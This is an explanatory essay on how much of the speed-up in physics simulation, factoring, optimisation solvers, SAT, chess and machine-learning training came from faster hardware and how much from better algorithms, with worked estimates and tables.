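Grace also quotes an example from the second volume in which algorithms contributed even more. From 1970 to 1995, faster computers sped up simulations of simple magnetic models by three orders of magnitude, and better algorithms sped them up by another seven. Algorithms therefore account for 70% of the speed-up on a log scale.

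Overall, she estimates that about half the improvement in physics simulations came from hardware, but she stresses that people had selected these examples because software had done well in them, and she recommends treating them as optimistic. The average simulation program has therefore probably gained less from algorithms than these charts suggest, though nobody seems to have measured a random sample.

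### From the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve

Factoring a number N means finding the primes whose product is N. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on this being hard when N is the product of two large primes.

To factor a number N, modern methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. Take N = 2,201. The squares of 47 and 49 leave remainders of 8 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 1,600, which is 40². Since 47 × 49 leaves a remainder of 102, the squares 102² and 40² leave the same remainder, and their difference is a multiple of 2,201. That difference equals 62 × 142, and 62 shares the factor 31 with 2,201, which is 31 × 71.

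The remainders 8 and 200 are easy to combine into a square because their only prime factors are the small primes 2 and 5. For a large N, a program collects millions or billions of such relations and then uses linear algebra to find a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times.

The quadratic sieve, from the early 1980s, looks for numbers that split into small primes among the values of x² − N, for x close to the square root of N. If a prime p divides one of these values, it also divides the value p places further on, so the program can mark multiples of p without testing each value. But the values have at least about half as many digits as N, and numbers that long rarely split into small primes.

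The number field sieve, which followed about a decade later, replaces each of these values with two much smaller numbers, calculated from two specially chosen polynomials. Both numbers must split into small primes, but when N is large this still happens more often than it does with the single larger value. For small N, the extra steps take more time than they save.

Leaving out some smaller terms, the costs of the two methods grow as

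quadratic sieve: exp[(ln N)^(1/2) (ln ln N)^(1/2)]

number field sieve: exp[1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

The smaller power of ln N makes the second cost grow more slowly. Going from 232 to 240 digits multiplies the cost of the quadratic sieve by 3.2 and that of the number field sieve by 2.25. The formulas give these gains from switching methods:

| Digits in N | Gain from the number field sieve | Log share, if hardware gained a factor of 10,000 |
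|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 (slower) | negative |
| 150 | 3 | 11% |
| 240 | 170 | 36% |
| 500 | 9 million | 63% |

These figures show the trend but are not reliable predictions. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, warn that such formulas are quite inaccurate because of the terms they leave out. The size at which the number field sieve overtakes the quadratic sieve in practice depends on the programs used.

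### Factoring records

Grace found that the largest number anyone had factored grew from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or about 5.5 digits a year. (The 768-bit number factored in 2009 has 232.) The computing used for each record also grew about ten-thousand-fold in the two decades after 1990, and she could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware.

Her factor of 10,000 measures the total computing used for each record, so it combines the effects of faster processors, more processors and longer runs. The older and newer records also use different units, which convert only roughly. Grace suggests comparing the computing used for each record with the amount expected for a number of that length, but finds no reasonable expectation to use. An expectation is hard to set because the formulas give different amounts for different methods.

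Boudot and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison. They factored RSA-240, a 240-digit (795-bit) number, in about 950 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). They also solved a discrete logarithm problem of the same size, which means finding an unknown exponent. For example, 5 cubed leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, so the discrete logarithm of 6 to base 5 is 3. The number field sieve solves both problems, with different final stages.

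They write that comparing RSA-240 with the 768-bit factoring record of 2009 "would have very limited meaning". Instead they compare their discrete logarithm with the 768-bit discrete logarithm record of 2016, because they had access to the same type of processor as the earlier team. Collecting relations, the most expensive stage, had taken that team about 4,000 core-years. By the formula, the new problem was 2.25 times as hard, so the old methods would have needed about 9,000:

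| | Older processor (Xeon E5-2660) | Newer processor (Xeon Gold 6130) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 methods | 9,000 core-years (calculated) | not tested |
| 2019 methods | 3,100 core-years (estimated from test runs) | 2,400 core-years |

The algorithmic factor is 2.9 and the hardware factor 1.3, so algorithms account for 81% of the combined gain on a log scale. But measuring in core-years leaves out one of the main improvements in hardware, the growing number of cores per chip. The newer processor has 16 cores and the original E5-2660 had 8, so comparing whole chips doubles the hardware factor to 2.6 and cuts the algorithms' share to 53%.

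The factor of 2.9 also depends on the formula's estimate of how much harder the new problem was. Without that estimate, the comparison shows only that the new team needed 22% less time for a larger problem on the same processors.

Boudot and colleagues credit the gain to their choice of parameters and to two ideas that specialists had known for some time. One was to sieve only one of the two numbers in each pair, then test the other number of each surviving pair in large batches. The other, used only for the discrete logarithm, was a different way of dividing the search into pieces. They do not say how much each contributed. As in the 1998 release of CPLEX, much of the progress came from applying old ideas. In their announcement, *795-bit factoring and discrete logarithms*, Boudot and colleagues say they also "vastly improved" the program.

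Choosing parameters well is hard because the stages affect one another. Collecting more relations takes longer but gives a smaller system of equations to solve at the end. The team therefore ran the sieve on small samples, generated billions of fake relations with similar statistics, and used them to predict the size of the final system. For the discrete logarithm, the prediction was within 10%. The simulations take a tiny fraction of the total computing time but need a lot of memory and disk space.

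The same team factored the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020. That was 18 digits more than the 2009 record, a gain of less than two digits a year, compared with 5.5 a year in Grace's data. However, the teams were no longer increasing their computing as fast as before. Boudot and colleagues' figures imply that the 2009 record took about 1,500 core-years, more than RSA-240 did. If the computing per record had kept growing a hundredfold each decade, as in Grace's data, the formula suggests that the 2019 software could have factored a number of about 290 digits, which would have nearly matched the old pace.

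## What the cases share, where they differ and how typical they are

This table collects the comparisons from the earlier sections. A cell is empty where nobody measured the figure or where the period is too short for a useful doubling time.

| Case | Period | Hardware factor | Algorithmic factor | Algorithms' log share | Hardware doubled every | Algorithms doubled every | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
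| LP, CPLEX | 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 | 52% | 1.5 years | 1.4 years | Several tests combined, separate hardware estimate |
| Production-planning LP | 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 61% | 1.5 years | 1.0 year | Old and new code on one type of PC, assumed hardware factor |
| LP, best solvers | 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 42% | 4.6 years | 6.3 years | Three of the four combinations |
| MIP, CPLEX, chained | 1991–2007 | | 29,530 | | | 1.1 years | Each version against the next |
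| MIP, CPLEX, direct | 1991–2007 | | 68 | | | 2.6 years | Oldest version against newest |
| MIP, best solvers | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 57% | 4.6 years | 3.5 years | Three of the four combinations |
| SAT | 1999–2019 | | | | | | All four combinations, counting solved formulas |
| Chess, Stockfish | 2013–2021 | 8 | 32 | 63% | 2.7 years | 1.6 years | Old engine given more time |
| Poisson's equation, 64 points a side | 36 years | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 50% | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | Operation counts |
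| Magnetic models | 1970–1995 | 1,000 | 10 million | 70% | 2.5 years | 1.1 years | Second-hand estimate |
| Discrete logarithm | 2016–2019 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 81% | | | Core-years on two processors |

Most of the shares lie between 42% and 63%. The 81% for the discrete logarithm falls to 53% if we compare whole chips instead of single cores, and the 70% for magnetic models comes from a report that argued for more simulation.

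Algorithms can account for similar shares of the speed-up even when their rates of progress are very different. LP software became about 66% faster each year from 1988 to 2004, but only 12% faster each year from 2001 to 2020. The algorithms' share fell only from 52% to 42%, because hardware progress also slowed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes algorithmic gains across computer science as on par with hardware gains, and often equivalent to doubling the available computing power every one to two years. Six of the nine algorithmic doubling times in the table fall within that range. The exceptions are Lodi's direct comparison of CPLEX versions and both results from Koch and colleagues, whose study is the most recent on LP and MIP and covers the most solvers.

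The hardware factors don't all measure the same thing, and a poorly matched one can make hardware and algorithms appear to have contributed equally. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on MIP solvers, multiplies a software factor of 780,000 for 1991 to 2015 by a hardware factor of about 570,000 for 1993 to 2015. The result is a total speed-up of around 450 billion, of which algorithms would account for 51% on a log scale. But the two factors are separate estimates, and the second implies that hardware doubled in speed every 14 months for 22 years. That is faster than any hardware in the table and looks more like the growth of the largest supercomputers, which also gain speed by adding processors. If hardware had instead doubled in speed every 1.5 years until 2004 and every 4.6 years afterwards, as in the two LP studies, it would have contributed a factor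 of about 2,100 since 1991, and the algorithms' share would be 64%.

### Larger gains on harder problems

In nearly every field, better algorithms helped most with the hardest problems. According to Koch and colleagues, Bixby found that CPLEX became 2.3 times faster on 677 LPs between 1997 and 2001, but more than 20 times faster on models with over 500,000 constraints. In an earlier study of MIP solvers from 1996 to 2011, models that were already quick to solve did not get faster, while many difficult ones sped up considerably. Grace saw the same tendency in the SAT competitions. In factoring and physics simulation, it follows from the formulas, since the computation needed by the better method grows more slowly with problem size.

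A single log share for a whole field therefore averages over very different users. Someone who solves small LPs may have gotten nearly all of their speed-up from new computers, while an airline with a huge crew-scheduling model may have gotten most of its speed-up from new software.

Whether progress looks steady or sudden depends on how many problems a study averages over. Grace found fairly smooth improvement from year to year, whereas Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found that individual algorithms improve in large, rare steps. These findings are compatible. Suppose that each year for 20 years, a different five models in a 100-model test set become 1,000 times faster to solve in a single jump. The geometric mean speed then rises by 41% a year, doubling every two years, although no single model improves steadily. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of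 Neural Networks* partly attributes the smooth MIP record to this kind of averaging.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* argues that the gains in MIP came from decades of small improvements to many solver components rather than from any single technique. But customers got many of these improvements at once, in the 1998 CPLEX release.

### Grace's overall estimate

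Grace concludes from her survey that algorithmic gains were roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. If she means gains on a log scale, algorithms account for a third to a half of the total, a slightly smaller share than in most rows of the table.

The range summarises very uneven evidence. In MIP, software speed doubled about once a year, which would make the algorithmic gain 150% as large as that of hardware doubling every 18 months. In the SAT competitions, the yearly gains of 5% to 15% were only 11% to 30% as large as the gains from hardware doubling at that rate. They were 33% to 93% as large as the slower hardware gains that Koch and colleagues measured, which is probably the fairer comparison because the competitions took place from 2007 to 2011.

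Grace's warning about hand-picked examples in physics simulation applies to other fields too. She thinks the production-planning model was very likely chosen for its large speed-up, and that MIP as a whole attracted attention after its performance had improved. Qualities that are easy to measure, such as speed, may also improve faster than others that matter to users, particularly when developers use the measurements to guide their work.

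A less famous example in her survey is a set of employee-scheduling problems from the University of Nottingham. The records cover 48 problems and 16 algorithms over nine years, but most combinations of problem and algorithm are missing, and the hardware varied. Some problems show no progress, often because researchers had published only two results and the later one was worse. Data like these are too patchy to calculate a speed-up factor, so they rarely appear in arguments about how fast algorithms improve.

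Grace recommends giving more weight to assessments planned before the outcome was known. By that standard, the studies of 2001 to 2020 are better evidence than the older success stories. Koch and colleagues chose their period partly to match the lifetime of EUROPT, a European working group on optimisation, and partly because older programs were hard to find and run. Fichte and colleagues also designed their SAT contest in advance, but they rejected recent competition formulas that were too large for the 1999 machine, which excluded problems that needed a new machine's larger memory. Both teams worked in fields where many people had spent decades improving solvers, so even these results may not be typical of software in general.

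### A sample from textbooks

Sherry and Thompson point out that PCAST, the US president's science council, had drawn its conclusion about algorithms from linear solvers alone. To avoid hand-picked examples, they went through 57 textbooks from 11 branches of computing and listed 113 families of algorithms. A family contains the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its entries. They then used more than 1,137 research papers to trace how each family had improved.

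They did not run any programs. Instead, they counted how the number of operations grows with the size of the input in the worst case, ignoring constant factors. Their yearly improvement rate is

(operations of the first algorithm / operations of the best algorithm)^(1/t) − 1

where t is the number of years.

One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, takes about n³ operations for a list of n numbers, and a method known by 1982 takes about n. For a million numbers, the later method is a trillion times faster, which is 93% a year when spread over the 42 years to 2019. For a thousand numbers, it is a million times faster, or 39% a year.

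Such gains turned out to be far from universal. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even for large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The rest lay in between. The results for three input sizes, with doubling times worked out from the median rates, were:

| Input size | Families that outpaced hardware | Median improvement per year | Median doubling time |
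|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5.0 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

*Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an undated conference paper by Sherry and Thompson, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at a factor of 50,000, measured by SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed. Over the 39 years of the SPECInt record, that is about 32% a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years. For the median algorithm family, algorithmic gains exceed hardware gains only at an input size of about a trillion.

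The conference paper appears to be an earlier draft, and its results are nearly the same. It covers 128 families instead of 113. Of those 128, 13% improved by more than 1,000% a year, and 17%, 30% and 45% outpaced hardware at the three sizes. The published version also measures matrix problems by the number of entries instead of rows. Neither change affected the median rates.

The enormous gains in 14% of families need careful interpretation because most came from replacing an exponential method with a polynomial one. One example is arranging data in a search tree so that common look-ups are quick. Trying every arrangement takes exponential time, but in 1971 Knuth published a method that takes about n³ operations, and Hu and Tucker published one that takes about n log n. With 1,000 items, no computer could ever have finished the exponential search, so no user experienced the calculated speed-up.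 But the new methods made a previously impossible problem easy, which faster hardware could not have done.

These families must also make up most of the 18% that outpaced hardware at an input size of 1,000, because without them only about 4% of all families did. Without them, the share was 16% at an input size of a million and 29% at a billion.

Leaving out constant factors seems to make little difference in most cases. Sherry and Thompson estimated the constants for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families and got nearly the same improvements as without them. One known exception is matrix multiplication, where the methods with the best growth rates have such large constants that nobody seems to have implemented them.

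### What a worst-case measure misses

The method has a bigger problem with SAT and MIP, because all known general algorithms for them can take exponential time in the worst case. Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement, since both would be too slow on the largest inputs. For a formula with a thousand variables, for example, an algorithm that takes 2^500 steps is as impractical as one that takes 2^1000.

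People rarely need to solve the worst case. Koch and colleagues write that most new MIP methods either exploit special structure in some models or fix a weakness on a particular class of problems. A solver can therefore become 50 times faster on real models without any change in its worst case. Clause learning can likewise speed up SAT solvers on practical problems without improving their worst case. Fichte and colleagues note that theory still does not explain well why solvers work in practice, so a measure based on theory could hardly capture the improvement.

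LP shows that the measure can also overstate progress. The usual versions of the simplex method can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems. The ellipsoid method, from the late 1970s, is polynomial, so Sherry and Thompson's rules would put LP among the families with enormous gains. Yet according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), nobody has made the method perform satisfactorily in practice. Steepest-edge pricing, which did speed up real solvers, would not count as an improvement under the same rules.

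The sample also leaves out methods that give approximate answers, use less memory or spread the same work over more processors, so it misses most of the recent progress in solving linear programs on graphics processors.

On the other hand, textbooks may favour problems where a clever method beats an obvious one, since these make good lessons. This would make the sample overstate algorithmic progress. The direction of the overall error is therefore unclear and probably differs between fields.

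We can still use the formula to see how unusual the history of solvers for Poisson's equation is. With n points a side, or n³ in total, the operation count fell from n⁷ to n³. Averaged from 1947 to 2019, that is an improvement of 14% a year for a thousand points, 29% for a million and 47% for a billion. These rates are roughly twice the median at each size, so Poisson's equation is a favourable example but not an extreme one.

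The most famous record, for LP from 1988 to 2004, shows exceptionally fast progress, while the later ones look fairly ordinary. The 66% a year in that record is more than twice the median rate even for inputs of a billion. The later 12% for LP is a little below the median for inputs of a million, and the 22% for MIP is between the medians for a million and a billion. These comparisons are rough, because the solver speed-ups were measured from running times on real problems.

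### Why the two gains are so often similar

Hardware and algorithms have improved at comparable rates, though there is no obvious reason why they should have. Large companies develop chips in expensive factories, with thousands of engineers who follow a common plan. Most algorithms come from small groups of researchers and programmers who borrow freely from one another.

The log scale makes the cases look more similar than they are. The algorithmic share is between one-third and two-thirds whenever the speed-up from algorithms is between the square root and the square of the speed-up from hardware. If hardware became 1,600 times faster, that range would run from a 40-fold algorithmic speed-up to one of about 2.6 million.

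#### Selection

Some of the remaining similarity comes from the choice of examples. People tend to quote comparisons in which algorithms kept up with Moore's law, because most readers already find Moore's law impressive. They rarely discuss problems whose best algorithm has not changed since 1965. Problems that went from impossible to easy also tend to be left out, because there is often no old running time from which to calculate a speed-up.

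Sherry and Thompson's results support this explanation. Nearly half of their algorithm families improved at a rate close to zero, 14% improved far faster than hardware, and the rest are spread out in between. Because the families don't cluster around the hardware rate, there is no coincidence to explain in this sample, although the worst-case measure may exaggerate the spread.

Selection of this kind does not fully explain the gains, because tests planned in advance showed similar ones. Koch and colleagues, who could have found no improvement at all, measured a ninefold speed-up from LP algorithms since 2001, against twentyfold from hardware. But they too studied a field in which companies compete to sell faster solvers, so their result is weak evidence about neglected problems.

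#### Methods that need fast machines

Another explanation is that faster machines make new methods worth using. Many good algorithms have a high overhead, so they save time only on problems that older machines could not handle.

A simple calculation shows how this could link the two gains. Suppose an old method needs about n^a operations and a new one about n^b, where b is smaller than a, and that because of the new method's overhead both take one night on the largest problem an old machine can handle. A machine H times faster lets the new method solve a problem H^(1/b) times larger in one night. On that problem, the new method is H^(a/b − 1) times faster than the old one. The algorithms' log share is then 1 − b/a:

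| Change of method | Advantage of the new method | Algorithms' log share |
|---|---|---|
| n³ to n² | √H | 33% |
| n² to n | H | 50% |
| n⁷ to n³ | H^(4/3) | 57% |

So if users keep moving to larger problems as machines improve, common changes of method produce gains of the same order as the hardware gain, without any process that balances the two. The calculation does not apply directly to SAT or MIP, where running time depends on much more than problem size.

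If this explanation is right, new software should have a smaller advantage on old machines than on new ones. Most studies cannot test this because nobody ran the new software on the old machine. Where researchers did, or imitated doing so, the results mostly fit this prediction. New software had a smaller advantage on old machines in both the SAT contest and Hippke's chess tests, though the time limit may explain part of the SAT result.

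The clearest example is PDHG, which became competitive in linear programming only on GPUs. Developers then had a reason to refine it, and *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports further improvements to both the algorithm and its GPU implementation.

Other gains were possible without better hardware, as the MIP experiments of 1983 and 1987 showed for cuts. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* calls the speed-up in the CPLEX release of 1998 independent of hardware. This is true in that the old and new versions ran on the same machine, but nobody tested whether the speed-up would have been as large on a machine from 1991.

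#### Faster experiments

Faster machines may also help researchers find better algorithms by letting them test more ideas, and solver development depends heavily on such tests. Bixby's comparison of twelve CPLEX versions could have taken up to 22 years on a single machine, or 35,000 years on a machine 1,600 times slower. A developer in 1991 had to judge a new idea on far fewer or far smaller models.

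If this explanation is right, algorithmic progress should slow when hardware progress does. The record in LP fits, since both slowed sharply after about 2004, but faster experiments do not explain why LP algorithms stood still. The hardware slowdown that Koch and colleagues found was for one job on one core. Developers can test each model on a different machine, so their capacity for experiments could keep growing as cores became cheaper. In chess, algorithmic progress did not slow at all, if the estimate by Stockfish's developers is right.

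Textbook algorithms fit this explanation less well. According to Sherry and Thompson, 34% of the known algorithm families improved during the 1970s, and the rate fell in later decades even though computers became far faster. They suggest that some algorithms had already reached the theoretical optimum, that the easiest ideas were gone, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods. Improvements in worst-case growth usually come from mathematical arguments, which may not require a computer. Faster experiments could still matter for tuning SAT and MIP solvers, where theory gives little guidance.

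#### Effort moving to the bottleneck

It is also possible that people work on whatever currently limits them. If machines improved quickly while algorithms stood still, better algorithms would become more valuable and attract more researchers. Better solver algorithms are less likely to slow hardware progress, because chip makers serve a much larger market. Fichte and colleagues note that the needs of modern algorithms can guide hardware design, but this probably affects which chips companies build more than how fast chips improve overall.

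Bixby saw essentially no improvement in LP software between 2004 and about 2015. It should have improved faster in those years if slower hardware progress drew more effort into algorithms. MIP fits that hypothesis somewhat better. Koch and colleagues write that hardware speed-ups have gone "mostly stale" while solvers still improve significantly with every release, although each new idea helps a smaller subset of models.

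A proper test would need figures on how many people worked on each problem and for how long. Grace explains that these are hard to get because, even when a chess program has a single author, nobody knows how much time that person spent on it or how many of the ideas came from other programmers.

The best evidence that developers shift their effort to the bottleneck comes from within software. By the late 1990s, the LPs at each node of a MIP search tree were quick to solve, and the main obstacle was the size of the tree. CPLEX's developers then worked on shrinking the tree and got their largest gain.

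## How machine learning's own record compares

Researchers have measured how much hardware and algorithms each contributed to progress in machine learning, so the split doesn't have to be inferred from solvers alone. Developers train a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Running the trained network is called inference. Most studies count the arithmetic operations used in training, called training compute. An algorithmic factor of 3 means developers can train an equally good network with a third of the operations.

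### Fixed scores and fitted formulas

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress in machine learning is to pick a score that an old network reached and find how little computation is needed to reach it today. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, using AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the surge of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five predictions include the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, the most efficient network could be trained to this score with 1/44 as many operations, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. The new network needed about four passes through the training images instead of 90, and each pass took half as many operations.

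The factor of 44 depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 passes, and stopping there would have cut the factor to 30. Hernandez and Brown also shrank the newer networks' step size smoothly during training instead of in jumps, which often made them look two to four times more efficient.

The choice of target score can matter even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows that it could change the estimated pace of progress by a factor of around ten. An old network can reach an easy score with a little more compute but might never reach a hard one.

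They instead fitted a formula to many published ImageNet results at once. The part of it that describes effective compute, on a log scale, is

0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute)

One year of progress therefore helps as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score halves every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu's published estimate is nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

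### Estimates for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a formula to 230 language models, 103 of them transformers, the design that now dominates the field. It estimated the gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of about 22,000, or 2.8 a year.

Following newer models is harder because they soon reach the top of any one benchmark, as the field calls its standard tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. On this scale GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

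capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k describes how much extra compute helps and b the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Models of the same generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so compute should explain the differences between them. The average k was 0.168. With this value, the b of the leading models rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

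Small changes in k greatly change the result. LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and a factor of 20. The data include only four models from each generation, and Ho and colleagues cannot explain why LLaMA 3.1 is so different. Their full range for the factor runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

Later work has not narrowed the range much. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated a factor of 2.1 a year by extrapolating from experiments with small networks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He gives the most weight to a study of inference, in which the compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. *The Closing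 Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, faster than most of these factors. But cheaper hardware and market forces contribute to that fall, so it does not measure algorithmic progress alone.

The estimates also share authors, so they are less independent than they look. Anson Ho worked on both fitted estimates for language models. Erdil, Besiroglu and Neil Thompson also worked on the earlier one, and Thompson contributed to the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Some of the agreement between the estimates may come from shared data and assumptions.

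### How much of the compute came from spending

The research institute Epoch AI (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year, their share of the combined gain on a log scale is log 3 / log 15, or 41%. With a factor of 6, it is log 6 / log 30, or 53%. Using either end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual compute growth, a factor of 4 to 6, changes these shares by only a few percentage points.

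The two shares are similar to those for solvers, most of which lie between 42% and 63%, but the similarity is misleading because the hardware factors measure different things. Most of the solver studies compared one ordinary computer with another, whereas a company that trains a model five times as large has usually bought or rented many more chips as well as better ones. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending.

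Price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys, is a closer match to the solver studies. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 49% a year for AI chips since 2023. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but Epoch AI estimates that it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. Over about nine years, that also works out to 49% a year.

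Replacing the factor of 5 with 1.49 changes the shares considerably:

| Estimate | Algorithmic factor per year | Algorithms' log share, all growth in compute | Algorithms' log share, price-performance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 32% | 65% |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 36% | 70% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3 | 41% | 73% |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 53% | 82% |
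| Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 50 | 71% | 91% |

The algorithms' share rises by 33 percentage points at a factor of 3 and by 29 at a factor of 6. The estimates cover different years, so these shares are approximate, but the shift is larger than the difference between the two central estimates.

The right column to use depends on the question. A laboratory with a fixed budget got most of its improvement from algorithms. For the largest models, spending mattered at least as much as better chips and often as much as algorithms. Dividing the yearly factor of 5 by the 1.49 for better chips leaves a factor of 3.4 for larger budgets, longer training runs and better use of the chips. If algorithms contribute a factor of 3, the log shares are about 15% for better chips, 45% for the factor of 3.4 and 41% for algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses similar yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware,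 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. Their log shares are 17%, 38% and 45%.

Company accounts make the growth in spending plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It estimates that spending grew by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they do not measure training budgets directly.

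Algorithms' share of the progress from 2012 to 2018 also depends on whether they are compared with the growth in training compute or with hardware improvement alone. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 25-fold algorithmic gain over that period by a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs. On those figures, algorithms contributed 20% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale. If compute had grown only about eightfold, as Moore's law would imply over six years, their share would have been 61%.

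*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives algorithms an unusually low share, 19%. It finds that compute at the frontier grew by a factor of close to 5,000, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers contributed a factor of only 7.5. However, the 7.5 excludes techniques that individual companies kept to themselves, and the compute that different developers needed for the same capability varied by a factor of up to 61.

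### What small experiments could reproduce

To try to account for the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with their predecessors, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. The newer activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A better way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a better way of rescaling signals inside the network by a factor of 1.87. New schedules for changing the step size during training reduced it by less than 5%.

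These factors do not multiply. Four of the changes should together have given a factor of 3.43, but when the experimenters reversed all four at once, the loss was only a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original because the other parts do not suit it. Switching off parts of a MIP solver one at a time can mislead in the same way.

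Altogether, the modern transformer was about six times as efficient as an LSTM, a leading earlier type of network. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly. For some improvements they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature: a factor of about 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters for each word, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. The total gain is still less than a factor of 100.

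Most of the missing gain appears only when the networks grow. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and measured their loss, which is lower the better a network predicts the next piece of text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. The rest fell in proportion to compute^(−0.093) for the transformers and compute^(−0.067) for the LSTMs. With these fitted curves, an LSTM would need this much more compute to match a transformer:

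| Operations used to train the transformer | Extra compute for the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 90 times |
| 10²⁰ | 540 times |
| 10²² | 3,200 times |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and this advantage multiplies by about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training data contributes another factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. Together, these two factors account for 88% of the gain on a log scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 does not depend on scale.

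*Algorithmic progress in language models* credited the transformer with a factor of about 7, or 20% of the gain on a log scale, but warned that this might be too low. The newer estimate puts the transformer's share at 72%.

The 3,360 is an extrapolation from small-scale measurements. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, and the 2023 figure is for nearly five orders of magnitude more compute. Even if the curve still passes through a measured point, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% can lower the total to 485 or raise it to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and little time learning to scale LSTMs, so better settings for large LSTMs could shrink the transformer's advantage.

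As with multigrid, the split between hardware and algorithms depends on the size of the problem. Gundlach and colleagues compare their results with a 32-fold hardware gain from a decade of Moore's law. At 10¹⁶ operations, the algorithmic gain might be only 20-fold, which would be 46% of the combined gain on a log scale. With the extrapolated 3,360-fold gain, the share would be 70%. A small laboratory and a large one that adopted the transformer in the same year could have gained very different amounts from it.

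This also makes it harder to separate algorithmic progress from spending. Suppose a developer pays for more compute each year to train a larger transformer, without changing its design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the algorithmic factor of such a series grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. It stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the design in their example has a constant twofold advantage. Part of the yearly factor of 3 or 6 may therefore come from larger budgets increasing the benefit of the transformer, a design from 2017.

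### Where the analogy with solvers weakens

#### Exact answers and graded quality

When an old and a new MIP solver both finish a problem, they have done the same job, because both have proved their answer optimal. Training a neural network has no such end point. More training usually improves the network a little, so the experimenter has to choose what level of performance is good enough. Chess engines present the same difficulty, but doubling their speed adds a roughly known number of rating points.

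Some old methods may never reach a modern score, in which case the algorithmic factor has no finite value. Hernandez and Brown suggest that DQN, an early game-playing network, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to play Go as well as AlphaGo, though nobody has tested this. Their factor of 44 also leaves out whatever made AlexNet possible, which is one reason they consider it an underestimate. Solver speed-up factors omit similar gains when an old program never finishes, but researchers can count the newly solved problems.

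#### Benchmarks that wear out

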